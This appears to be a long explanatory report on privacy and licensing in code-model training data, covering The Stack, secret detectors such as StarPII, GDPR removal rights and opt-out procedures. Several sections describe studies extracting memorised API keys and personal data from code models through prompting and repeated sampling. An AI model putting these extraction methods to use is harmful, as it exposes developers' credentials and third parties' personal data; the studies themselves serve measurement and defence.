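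The benchmark has 4,187 widely copied Python functions from files with a licence notice at the top. Each model had to complete a function given its start. If the result met the four conditions, Xu and colleagues asked the model for the licence.

| Model (2024) | Copied functions | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
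| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |
| StarCoder2-15B-Instruct | 13 (0.31%) | 23% of 13 | no cases |

The respectable scores for permissive code may reflect little knowledge. Apache-2.0 covers about 84% of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "Apache-2.0" would do about as well as GPT-4o. According to the paper, the models were also shown the comments at the top of the file. If these still contained the licence notice, some models may have copied the answer from it.

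The headline result, that models do especially badly on copyleft code, rests on 25 cases across all 14 models, and the models answered only two correctly. Copyleft functions make up 27% of the benchmark but only 6% of the copied functions. This may be because companies removed much copyleft code from their training data or filtered it from the output, though the benchmark can't show which.

The overall score is misleading. Xu and colleagues combine the share of functions copied (N) with the accuracy on permissive code (P) and copyleft code (C):

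score = [(1 − N) + 2P + 4C] / 7

A model that copied no copyleft functions received a C of 1. StarCoder2 copied none, so it scored 0.78 even though it got the licence right in only 3 of 13 cases. GPT-4o scored 0.39.

These models are all old now, and there seems to be no comparable test of current ones. The copying rates also don't apply to everyday programming, because the benchmark consists of functions that developers have copied into many projects, which models are more likely to have memorised. According to Bifolco and colleagues, *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT reproduced more copyleft code when the prompt included more of the surrounding program.

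Another approach is to train a model to identify its sources. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, added a tag for the source dataset to each training example, and the trained models identified the right dataset about 96% of the time. But there were only five possible datasets, none of them a code corpus. A tag such as "The Stack" would not identify whose notice a programmer should include, and Mo and colleagues think tags for individual examples would require too much computation.

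### A correct credit for Ana's script

Suppose a model reproduces Ana's script, a tool traces it to her repository, and the programmer who asked for the code adds her MIT notice. The programmer has then met the terms of the licence.

Tom's phone number is now in one more program, and the link that proves where the code came from also leads to the file containing his number. Better tracing therefore makes the number slightly easier to find. If the model also reproduced Ana's API key, a thief can use the notice beside it to help work out whose account the key opens. Crediting the exploit's author doesn't stop the exploit from taking control of a router.

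A programmer who knows where code came from can check whether the original project has since fixed ordinary security faults in it. The programmer needs a link to the project and a reason to follow it, but an MIT notice does not provide either.

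## Personal data and secrets in datasets and in trained models

Crediting a script's author does not remove personal data or secrets from the script, such as someone else's phone number or the author's live API key. Public code contains so many of these details that dataset builders can look for them only with software, which misses some and removes other text by mistake. Anyone who downloads the dataset can read the details that the software missed. If a model memorises them, it may also output them to people who have never seen the dataset.

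### What code files contain

While BigCode was preparing the training data for its StarCoder models, 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries searched 12,000 files from The Stack, each about 50 lines long, for personal data and secrets (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023, *StarCoder*). They marked 22,950 items, 287 of them ambiguous.

| Type | In ordinary code | In licence headers | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
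| Email addresses | 5,470 | 3,141 | 1,407 |
| Names | 2,477 | 3,105 | 318 |
| Usernames | 780 | 503 | 328 |
| IP addresses | 2,526 | | |
| ID numbers | 1,702 | | |
| Passwords | 598 | | |
| Keys | 308 | | |

More than half of the names were in licence headers. Keys and IP addresses are overrepresented in the table because Li and colleagues used existing detection tools to pick 7,100 of the files, so that they would have enough examples of the rare types.

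Files also contain kinds of personal data that the workers weren't asked to find. Developers fill tests and examples with records of customers, patients and employees. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists phone numbers, home addresses, dates of birth, medical records and credit card numbers among the personal information that commonly appears in repositories. Many of the people in these records are probably invented, but a reader often can't tell from the file.

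### Secrets on public GitHub

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. GitGuardian sells secret-scanning software, so it has an interest in large numbers, but it discards doubtful cases and reran its current software on data back to 2021 to keep the years comparable. Most of the increase comes from the growing amount of code. Public commits rose by 43% in the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

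GitGuardian also retests old secrets to see whether they still work.

| Year of exposure | New secrets found | Valid secrets that still worked when retested |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 million | no figure |
| 2022 | 14 million | 64% |
| 2023 | 18 million | 66% |
| 2024 | 21 million | 70% |
| 2025 | 29 million | 77% |

The percentages cover only secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as valid. Even so, most people whose working credentials leaked in 2022 had not cancelled them by January 2026.

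GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories. At that rate, about 12.5 million of the 224 million repositories in the full version of The Stack v3 would contain one. The real number is probably lower, because the dataset has no commit history and leaves out files under copyleft and other non-permissive licences.

### How detectors find them

The simplest detectors use regular expressions, which describe patterns in text. Email addresses have an obvious pattern, and some companies give all their API keys the same opening letters and length. Passwords have no fixed form, so these detectors can only look for nearby words such as "password".

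Other detectors measure randomness. The entropy of a string, in bits per character, is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of the string taken up by character c. A string of identical characters scores 0, and keys score high because computers generate them at random. The trouble is that plenty of harmless text scores high as well. The word `password` scores 2.75 and a typical 40-digit git hash about 3.7, but the function name `deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream` scores 4.04. A random key written in hexadecimal digits can't score above 4. Entropy is therefore useful only in combination with other clues, such as the name of the variable that holds the string.

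Trained detectors learn these clues from labelled examples. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, with about 125 million parameters, on 7,878 of the annotated files. To add training examples of keys and passwords, they first had two older models label another 18,000 files. They kept a suspected key or password only if a word such as "key" or "auth" came shortly before it. Hugging Face now uses the resulting detector under the name StarPII.

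The table shows the results on 4,000 files that the detector had not seen. Precision is the share of flagged items that are of the stated type, and recall is the share of real items that the detector flags.

| Type | StarPII precision | StarPII recall | Regex precision | Regex recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 97.7% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| IP addresses | 90.1% | 93.9% | 71.3% | 87.7% |
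| Names | 86.5% | 97.4% | | |
| Passwords | 70.9% | 96.0% | | |
| Keys | 62.4% | 80.8% | 3.6% | 49.2% |
| Usernames | 52.2% | 74.8% | | |

Regular expressions detect email addresses almost as well as StarPII, but they are nearly useless for keys, since fewer than 4% of the strings they flagged as keys were real. Li and colleagues did not redact usernames because they considered the detection results for them too weak.

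The reported recall for keys is uncertain and probably too high. The test files contained only 118 keys, so chance could have moved the figure by about seven percentage points either way. Li and colleagues checked 300 files by hand and found that the crowd workers had missed about 9% of keys, and the test doesn't count a key as missed by the detector if the workers overlooked it too. Many of the files were in the sample because an older tool had flagged something in them, which favours keys that are easy to find. Before running the detector on the whole dataset, they also set it to ignore any key that had fewer than nine characters or didn't look like gibberish, which reduces false alarms but can only lower recall.

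### A corpus with a million secrets

Suppose a corpus contains 500,000 keys and 500,000 passwords, and StarPII does as well on them as it did in the test.

| | Found | Missed | Harmless strings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 404,000 | 96,000 | 244,000 |
| Passwords | 480,000 | 20,000 | 197,000 |
| Total | 884,000 | 116,000 | 440,000 |

Even if only one in twenty of the missed secrets still worked, the redacted corpus would contain about 5,800 working credentials. A thief needs only one, so the number of secrets left behind matters more than the share removed. The figures in the last column are probably too low, because BigCode's test files contained far more secrets than ordinary code does. In a real corpus, the detector scans much more harmless text for every secret it finds, so it makes more mistakes.

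StarPII also does badly on Ana's script. It has no category for phone numbers, so Tom's number would almost certainly stay in. His name almost certainly would too, because Li and colleagues ignored any detected name without a space, and the comment says only "Tom". StarPII has roughly a four-in-five chance of catching the API key.

However, the detector doesn't distinguish names in licence headers from names elsewhere. Li and colleagues had planned to leave header names alone, but dropped the plan because the model was bad at telling the difference. If Ana had put her full name in a copyright line at the top of the file, StarPII would probably have replaced it with a placeholder, damaging a notice that the MIT licence requires, and still left Tom's number in place.

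### Newer detectors and benchmarks

Newer detectors can be compared on CredData, a collection of code with realistic but artificial credentials. OpenAI (2026) used it to test its Privacy Filter, a trained detector for personal data and secrets. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), also from OpenAI, used it to test a method that flags any short passage to which a publicly available language model gives a low probability. The method beat two widely used rule-based scanners, Gitleaks and detect-secrets, but did worse than the Privacy Filter and another specialised detector. It scored only 0.47 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Secrets tend to be surprising to the model, but so is much ordinary code, which is far more common than secrets.

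Even several tools combined miss some secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 confirmed credentials from live web applications. Nine production scanners and a general-purpose AI model, Claude Opus, together missed 27 of them, or 14%. Claude Opus on its own found 166. These rates may not apply to The Stack, which contains repositories rather than web applications, but scanners look for much the same strings in both.

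Two benchmarks from June 2026 test redaction in ordinary text instead of code. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that a rule-based detector had a recall of just 7% on the most sensitive categories, and that large language models did much better. *REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 200 documents. The best models averaged 0.71 out of 1, and OpenAI's Privacy Filter scored 0.58. The 85 people who were also given the task mostly agreed with the benchmark on what must be redacted and what could stay, but they agreed only 47.7% of the time on items whose sensitivity depends on context. No detector can be fully accurate on these items, because people don't agree on the right answer.

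### One redacted release and one raw release

Hugging Face ran StarPII on the training set of The Stack v3 and replaced names, email addresses, keys and passwords with placeholders, and IP addresses with artificial ones. The dataset's documentation gives no accuracy figures for this release, but Hugging Face says that "detection is imperfect" and that emails, IP addresses and keys may remain.

The full corpus is unredacted, but it follows the same licence rule and has the same open data licence as the redacted release. A licence check would therefore give the same result for both, and the difference in privacy comes entirely from the redaction.

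The full corpus also weakens the protection of the training set, because users can trace a redacted file to its raw version. Version 2 had a similar weakness. Hugging Face removed personal data before training StarCoder2, but told a user that the original files at Software Heritage still contained it.

One reason to publish raw files is that researchers can't study leaked secrets or build better detectors from text with the secrets already removed. The computing time needed for scanning may have been another. Li and colleagues needed 800 hours of A100 GPU time to scan 815 GB. At that rate, the training set would take about 15,600 hours and the full corpus about 112,000.

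Neither reason explains why the email addresses are still there. Few researchers need them, and in BigCode's test a regular expression, which runs without a GPU, found 97.5% of the addresses with few mistakes. Hugging Face could have removed most email addresses from the full corpus with little computing power, and offered the raw version only to researchers who had a use for it.

### How models memorise text

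A language model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. General knowledge of a programming language helps it predict most tokens, but not the next character of a random key, which it can predict well only if it has memorised the key.

Repetition makes this much more likely, because training on each copy adjusts the model's parameters towards the same sequence. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* calls duplicated data a major catalyst for privacy risks. Code is especially prone to the problem because developers copy so much of it.

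To measure memorisation, researchers often plant artificial secrets in the training data and try to extract them from the trained model. Tyagi and colleagues created 100 private values, such as account numbers and recovery codes, and put each one in 100 training examples. They gave the trained model roughly the first three-quarters of a value, had it generate the rest 128 times, and counted the value as extracted if at least one answer was close enough. They extracted 66% of the values when they fine-tuned an existing model on the examples, and 97% when they trained a model from scratch.

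These rates describe a deliberately severe test. If a model produces the right ending with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹²⁸

A model that produces the correct value only 1% of the time would therefore fail the test in 72% of cases. Real attackers may well have 128 attempts, but they seldom know three-quarters of a secret, and most secrets don't appear in 100 training examples. The test is better for comparing defences than for predicting how often a model will leak secrets.

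### Tests on commercial models

Researchers who test commercial models can't plant secrets in the training data and usually don't know what it contains, so they look for outputs that match real information on GitHub. CodexLeaks did this in 2023 for Codex, an early OpenAI model now long outdated, and found that the model could reproduce personal information from its training data.

Ge and colleagues tested five more recent models, three from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek, though these too are now old. They asked the models to write programs that handle personal data, and then to write tests for those programs, which need example values. They ran 6,000 test cases on each model. They used another AI model to discard obviously invented values, then searched GitHub and kept the values that appeared in one to 100 places. Two researchers checked the remaining values by hand.

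| Average per model | OpenAI models | DeepSeek models |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Test cases that the model answered | 3,642 | 4,146 |
| Plausible values | 1,489 | 1,457 |
| Values with a suitable match on GitHub | 302 | 195 |
| Confirmed by hand | 105.7 | 79.5 |
| Confirmed leaks per thousand test cases | 17.6 | 13.3 |

The researchers call their count a conservative lower bound, because some leaked values may since have disappeared from GitHub. But coincidental matches could make the count too high. The highest rate for the OpenAI models, 50 per thousand, was for dates of birth. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so an invented date can easily match a real person's date of birth. A match for a long email address or a random key is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

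More than half of the confirmed leaks from the OpenAI models involved types of data that StarPII doesn't redact, such as usernames, home addresses and dates of birth, so even a perfect detector for StarPII's categories would have left them in the training data.

In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on short programs, each containing a different real API key, and then tried to recover the keys using only the models' text output. Of every 100 keys, they recovered 35 on average from two of the models and 49 from the third. Asking each model for its most likely continuation recovered between 28 and 44, so the more sophisticated part of their method added fairly little. They recovered about 60 of every 100 Google keys, but only 6 to 17 of every 100 OpenAI keys.

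Most of the keys that the models produced were made up. Even after Zhao and colleagues filtered out implausible ones, only 2% to 24% of the rest were real, depending on the provider, so an attacker would have to try many false keys. The recovery rates also come from models fine-tuned on only 100 short examples at a time, whereas one key in a corpus of billions of files has much less influence on a model.

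Zhao and colleagues then tested three deployed models: Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They show six keys from these models, with the middle of each hidden. All six had matches on GitHub, but the researchers did not try to use them, for ethical reasons. They don't report how many attempts they made or how many false keys the models produced, so the result shows that such leaks happen but not how often.

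Checking against GitHub also misses leaks of information that is no longer public there. If a developer deleted a key before the search and a model reproduced it, these studies would count the key as invented, even though the model would be revealing something an attacker could no longer find on the site.

### Defences and what they cost

Deduplication is the easiest defence, and most builders already do it to save computing time. It reduces the number of times a model sees each file, which makes the model less likely to memorise the contents. But builders compare whole files. If a developer pastes the same key into 40 different programs, all 40 copies stay in the dataset because the programs aren't near-duplicates. Deduplication also doesn't stop people from finding a key by searching the dataset directly, since one copy is enough.

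Tyagi and colleagues propose leaving surprising passages in the training text but not teaching the model to predict them. This cut the extraction rate in fine-tuning from 66% to 2%, with little visible loss in the model's ability to program. OpenAI's Privacy Filter did little to reduce extraction in the same test, probably because many of the private values were account numbers and folder names that don't look like standard personal data. The method also made models less likely to copy individual programmers' stylistic habits, which can identify someone but which no redaction tool looks for. It protects only the model, so a company that also publishes the training data still publishes the secrets.

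Differential privacy is the only one of these methods with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single item in the training data can affect the result. Formally, a training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one item, and for any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. In practice, the training software limits each example's influence and adds random noise. The noise makes the model worse, especially at code, where one wrong symbol can stop a program from running.

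In *PrivCode*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) use a two-stage method to protect private training data. They first train a small model on the private code with differential privacy and have it write artificial code. They then discard the programs that fail to run or don't do what was asked, and fine-tune a larger model on the rest. With ε set to 4, none of the planted secrets leaked, while models trained without the protection leaked up to 100% of them. The larger models performed close to unprotected ones on programming tests.

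The guarantee is weaker than this result suggests. With ε at 4, e^ε is about 55, so a given output could be up to 55 times as likely because one snippet was in the data. The guarantee also covers only single snippets. If a key appears in 100 of them, the effective ε rises to 400 and the guarantee is meaningless, so differential privacy needs thorough deduplication first. Liu and colleagues also treat the instruction or opening comment before a piece of code as public, and protect only the code that follows. If Tom's number were in such a comment, it would not be protected.

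The best remedy for a leaked secret is to revoke it, because a revoked key is harmless in every copy and every model. But a company may have copied one key into several repositories, build systems and servers, and revoking it stops all of them from working until somebody has replaced it everywhere. GitGuardian says many teams do nothing because they are afraid of causing a failure. In a joint project with Google, it found leaked private keys for 2,600 website certificates that were still valid. It sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% replied. The certificates were revoked only after GitGuardian and Google went to the authorities that had issued them.

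People cannot revoke leaked personal data as they can a password or an API key. They can change a phone number, with some inconvenience, but not a date of birth or a medical history.

### "It was public already"

The argument that everything in an unredacted dataset was already public is reasonable for a key that is still on GitHub. Others besides GitGuardian scan new commits, so Ana should assume that somebody copied her key soon after she published it. In one respect, a snapshot like The Stack v3 exposes less than GitHub does, because it leaves out each project's history. When a developer removes a key from the current version of a file, the key usually stays in that history, which anyone can search on GitHub.

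The argument is much weaker for anything that people have since taken down. In the eleven months between Hugging Face's crawl and the release of The Stack v3, developers deleted repositories, made them private or erased their history, but the dataset still contains the files as they were. Many of the keys in those files probably still work, since few people revoke them. Removing the files from later versions of the dataset doesn't affect copies that users have already downloaded or models trained on them. The Turing Way, a data science handbook, notes in its account of BigCode that people have asked for their personal data to be removed from The Stack, but that removing specific information from a trained model is an unsolved problem.

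Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same thing happen on a smaller scale in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, a study of 17,022 "skills", small packages of instructions and code that extend AI agents. After they reported the passwords and keys left in these packages, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases. But secrets deleted from the original repositories were still available in more than 50 forks, which are copies other people had made earlier.

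A large dataset also makes information easier to find and combine. Someone looking for a person on GitHub has to know what to search for and work within the site's search limits, which don't apply to a bulk query of The Stack v3. A name in one project, an employer's server address in another and a phone number in a third may each reveal little, but together they can identify someone and show where they work.

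Brynjólfsson and colleagues base their benchmark on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which information should flow in ways that fit the setting it came from. They point out that a phone number in a public directory isn't equivalent to the same number in a medical record. Tom's number was meant for colleagues whose router test had failed. It became technically public when Ana uploaded the script, but Tom had no say in the matter and might not accept its inclusion in a dataset that thousands of strangers can search.

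## Data protection law and requests for removal

European law gives Tom rights over his phone number, which was published without his agreement. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to organisations that collect, store or publish information about identifiable people, even if the information is already public. A copyright licence doesn't change this. Hugging Face lets developers remove their repositories from The Stack, but that does little for people like Tom, whose details are in somebody else's repository.

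### Personal data in source files

The GDPR protects only living people, but it defines personal data broadly. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators that enforce the GDPR. According to its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), personal data includes both details that identify someone directly, such as names and contact details, and details that somebody could realistically link to a person.

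| Item in a source file | Personal data? |
|---|---|
| Ana's name in a copyright line | Yes |
| Tom's number in a comment | Yes |
| A GitHub username | Usually, because it leads to a profile |
| A company's `info@` address | Usually not |
| An API key | Possibly, if it leads to one person's account |
| An invented patient in a test file | No |
| A real patient's record in a test file | Yes, with extra protection for health data |

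The GDPR applies to the files in a code corpus that contain personal data, even if most of the files contain none.

Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is responsible for complying. Hugging Face is responsible for collecting and publishing The Stack, and a company that downloads it to train a model is responsible for its own use. The board's guidelines don't fully cover public datasets, because the guidelines leave out organisations that only hold scraped data for others to train on. But Hugging Face also trains models, and the GDPR treats publishing personal data as a use in its own right. Hugging Face has a large office in Paris, so the GDPR probably covers its work on The Stack. It might not cover a university with no presence in Europe.

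### Why a licence is not a legal basis

Anyone who processes personal data under the GDPR needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 (consent, a contract, a legal duty, someone's vital interests, a public task or legitimate interests), and a copyright holder's permission is not one of them.

Consent comes closest, but it must be specific and informed, and it must come from the person the data describes, who can withdraw it at any time. Ana can't consent for Tom, and it is doubtful whether the MIT licence counts as consent even for her own name, since it doesn't mention personal data. The EDPB says that people don't consent to scraping by putting their data on an open web page.

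BigCode's own account of its legal position was vague, and The Turing Way describes the legal basis for the data collection as "still evolving" under both fair use and the GDPR. For a private organisation, the only realistic legal basis under the GDPR is legitimate interests. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out a three-step test for relying on it.

1. **Interest.** The organisation needs a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Making research on code models reproducible would probably qualify.
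2. **Necessity.** The organisation must need the personal data for that purpose and have no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the organisation's interest.

Copyright matters at the first step because an interest that is contrary to the law can't be legitimate. The board gives breaches of intellectual property rights as an example. If Hugging Face had no right to publish the unlicensed files in The Stack v3, its position under privacy law would also be weaker.

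The second step is difficult to satisfy for the full corpus, because the redacted training set shows that a model can be trained without real email addresses. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on another purpose, such as research on leaked secrets, and explain why that purpose requires making everyone's details public.

The third step depends partly on what people could reasonably expect. Ana put her own name on a public site, and the board's rule of thumb is that people who do this are more likely to expect others to use the data. Her licence also invited strangers to copy the file, which supports that conclusion. Tom did neither. A patient whose record a careless developer pasted into a test file has the strongest case of all.

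The EDPB also describes a text-model developer that would generally pass the balancing test. The developer uses only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public themselves, and respects copyright. It also limits memorisation, restricts problematic output, makes it easier for people to exercise their rights and publishes its sources. This is the closest European regulators come to accepting the permissive-licence argument, but respecting copyright is only one of the conditions.

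Processing health data and other sensitive categories requires a further exception under Article 9. The board suggests some leniency for developers who collect such data by accident, if they take steps to prevent its collection and spread. That would help little with a raw public release, because publishing the data spreads it.

The EDPB took comments on these guidelines until 30 October 2026 and doesn't appear to have adopted a final version yet.

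### The complaints about GHTorrent

Researchers faced these questions long before anyone trained large models on code. GHTorrent, a searchable copy of GitHub's records of projects, users and their activity, included developers' email addresses. Researchers used the addresses to invite developers to take part in studies, and many developers complained about the unwanted mail. One team also used the addresses to find developers' Google+ profiles and work out their gender.

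The Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht examined the dispute in *Is it legal for GHTorrent to aggregate Github user data?*, which compares the project with Google. In 2014 the EU's highest court had held Google responsible for how it combines and presents public information. By that reasoning, GHTorrent needed its own legal basis, and neither the public source of the data nor the project's scientific purpose supplied one. ICTRecht concluded that GHTorrent could rely on legitimate interests if it really needed the addresses and protected the people concerned, most simply by offering an opt-out.

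ICTRecht also suggested replacing each address with a hash, so that researchers could match records without being able to email anyone. Hashing gives weaker protection than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them and look for matches.

GHTorrent's founder, Georgios Gousios, described the project's response in *The #issue32 incident* (May 2016). He reported that GHTorrent had stopped including names and email addresses in its main database files, created an opt-out and asked researchers to sign a form if they needed the private data. That was a sensible compromise, but one of his slides says that "facts are not personal data", which is wrong because a person's phone number is both.

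The dispute arose under an older EU directive, but the GDPR kept the relevant rules. Hugging Face published email addresses in the full corpus of The Stack v3 a decade after GHTorrent stopped publishing them in bulk.

GitHub took a similar view of scraping when a recruitment site called GeekedIn collected GitHub profiles and left the database exposed. GitHub told Hunt, in *8 million GitHub profiles were leaked from GeekedIn's MongoDB*, that it allowed scraping for research or archiving only if people's information was used for the purpose for which they had provided it. A developer who gave GitHub an email address so that colleagues could report bugs might fairly say that inclusion in a training corpus is a different purpose.

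### What the research provisions allow

Research isn't a seventh legal basis. A researcher still needs one of the six, but the GDPR then relaxes some other duties.

Organisations must normally tell people that they have obtained their data. Article 14 makes an exception if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and mentions research in particular. According to the EDPB, a developer who collects 20 years of forum posts without direct identifiers needn't contact every author, but one who collects two years of discussions among 5,000 people, along with their full names and email addresses, should write to them.

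A code corpus falls somewhere in between. The files contain many contact details, but many are old, and nobody can tell how many people they describe. A message to every address in The Stack would also closely resemble the unwanted mail that GHTorrent's users sent. A builder who relies on the exception must at least publish a notice about the data and its sources.

The GDPR also lets researchers refuse an erasure request if granting it would seriously impair their research. One deletion from a corpus of billions of files would rarely do that.

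In return, Article 89 requires safeguards. Researchers who can achieve their purpose without identifying anyone must do so, which again favours the redacted release over the raw one. Jones, a software researcher, asks on his blog whether someone who blogs and is writing a book can claim to be doing scientific research, and reports that the exception may involve a fair amount of paperwork.

### The rights to object and to erasure

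When an organisation relies on legitimate interests, Article 21 lets people object for reasons relating to their own situation. The organisation must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure if their objection succeeds, if the organisation no longer needs the data, or if it had no right to use the data. The organisation normally has one month to respond, and may take two more months in complex cases.

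If a corpus builder has published personal data that it is asked to remove, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data about the request. That could mean writing to everyone known to have downloaded the dataset.

These rights can apply to files that copyright law lets a builder keep. If Ana had chosen Apache-2.0, which is irrevocable, she couldn't withdraw permission for her code, but she might still be able to have her name erased. The builder couldn't just delete her name from the notice, because the licence requires every copy to keep it. Removing the whole file would avoid the conflict.

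The EDPB recommends going further than the law requires, for example by letting people opt out before training starts without giving a reason, or by waiting between collecting the data and using it. Hugging Face finished its crawl for The Stack v3 eleven months before the release, but a delay helps only people who know about the collection.

If a builder breaks the rules, regulators can fine the builder or order part of the dataset deleted. In serious cases they can order the whole dataset deleted, or even a model trained on it. No regulator appears to have made such an order about a code corpus.

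### The EU's proposed changes

The EU may soon relax some of these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws that aims to cut companies' costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The proposal would confirm that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests and give people an unconditional right to object.

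On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow, and to make AI training easier (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) notes that the package could also create an explicit legal basis for sensitive data that remains in a dataset by accident, if the developer has robust safeguards.

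Critics see a large loss of privacy. Rudl (2026) writes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the member states would open personal data to AI training and weaken data protection. In *AI*, the Austrian campaign group noyb (2026) calls the changes "massive loopholes for AI".

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament also has to agree, and its talks stalled at one point after a split within its largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article from Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation. Even the Commission's version wouldn't make a copyright licence a legal basis for processing personal data. If the unconditional right to object survives the negotiations, it could help Tom more than the present rules do, because he wouldn't have to explain why he wanted his number removed.

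### "Publicly available" information in US state law

The United States regulates privacy largely through state laws, which treat public information very differently. California's Consumer Privacy Act excludes "publicly available" information from its definition of personal information. The exclusion covers information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information made public by someone the person shared it with, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience. Virginia and several other states have similar rules.

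Ana's name in a copyright line is clearly exempt. Tom's number is harder to classify. He gave it to Ana so that colleagues could call him about a router test, but he may never have said it was only for them. The exemption probably doesn't cover a patient record that an employee uploaded unlawfully.

Many corpus builders fall outside California's privacy law, which applies mainly to larger businesses and leaves out most universities and charities. The argument that the data "was public already" has real legal support in the United States, but in Europe it is at best one factor in a balancing test.

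### How removal from The Stack works

BigCode created its opt-out to give developers control over their code, not specifically to comply with privacy law. BigCode's *Datasets* explains the procedure:

1. The developer looks up their repositories with an online tool called "Am I in The Stack?".
2. They post a request as an issue, a public entry on a GitHub project's list of tasks. They can name all their repositories or only some, and can include their commits and the issues they have written.
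3. BigCode checks that they own the repositories.
4. BigCode leaves the repositories out of the next version and keeps a record of the request, so that a later crawl doesn't bring them back.
5. People who have downloaded the dataset must switch to the newest permitted version.

Hugging Face uses the same tool and request system for version 3, and removes the repositories before each patch release.

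The opt-out differs from an erasure request under the GDPR in several ways.

| | The Stack's opt-out | GDPR erasure request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | The owner of a repository | The person whom the data describes |
| What they can have removed | Repositories, commits and issues | Their own personal data |
| Need for a reason | None | One of the grounds in the law |
| Deadline | The next version | One month, or three in complex cases |
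| Form | A public GitHub issue | Any form, including a private email |

The opt-out is more generous in one respect, because developers can remove ordinary code without giving a reason. But a public request is a poor way to deal with exposed personal data, since a developer who asks for a repository to be removed because it contains a home address tells readers where to find it. For version 1, Hugging Face also gives an email address for complaints, which avoids this problem. Its documentation for version 3 describes only the route for developers.

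Few people have used the procedure.

| Date | Requests or removals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 requests covering 299 repositories | Kocetkov and colleagues |
| 2023, before StarCoder's training | 44 people had opted out | The Turing Way |
| Late 2023, before StarCoder2's training | 1,561 repositories removed, with 22,066 files | Lozhkov and colleagues |
| By February 2026 | 1,664 issues in the request system | Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* |

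The 22,066 files are less than 0.001 per cent of the more than three billion in version 2 of The Stack. Most developers have probably never heard of the dataset, and some of those who have may not think a request is worth the trouble, so the small share does not mean that everyone else was content.

Those who did ask often waited a long time. BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months, but version 1.2 covered requests made up to 9 February 2023, and version 1.3, the next release in that series, came after 29 July 2026. Somebody who missed the first deadline by a day could have waited almost three and a half years for their code to be removed from version 1. In a post on the dataset's discussion page, AverseABFun complained that the first request in the current system had gone unanswered for more than a year. Many requests are still open on GitHub, but BigCode can remove code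 without closing the issue, so this doesn't prove that it ignored them.

In version 1.3, Hugging Face also removed the repositories of users and organisations that no longer exist on GitHub. This helps developers who have deleted their accounts, because they can no longer easily prove that they owned a repository. It doesn't help people who deleted a single repository but kept their account.

### What a removal request doesn't reach

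The Stack's opt-out works by repository, so if Ana removes her project, a copy of her script in another developer's repository can stay. The copy may then replace hers in the training set, where Hugging Face keeps one file from each group of near-duplicates. In the full corpus, Hugging Face lists every repository that contains a given file, so it could easily find all the exact copies. Whether it should remove them depends on the reason for the request. The MIT licence allowed the other developer to copy the code, and they may want it in the corpus, but the licence doesn't give them a right to publish Tom's number.

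Code removed from a new version of The Stack can remain in older copies. People had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023, according to The Turing Way. Users of version 1 agree to update their copies, but Hugging Face can't check what they keep. The developer arborelia found that Hugging Face had removed their repositories from version 2.1 but was still distributing version 2.0.1, which contained them. Version 2 consists of references to files in the Software Heritage archive, and those files remain there unless the developer makes a separate request.

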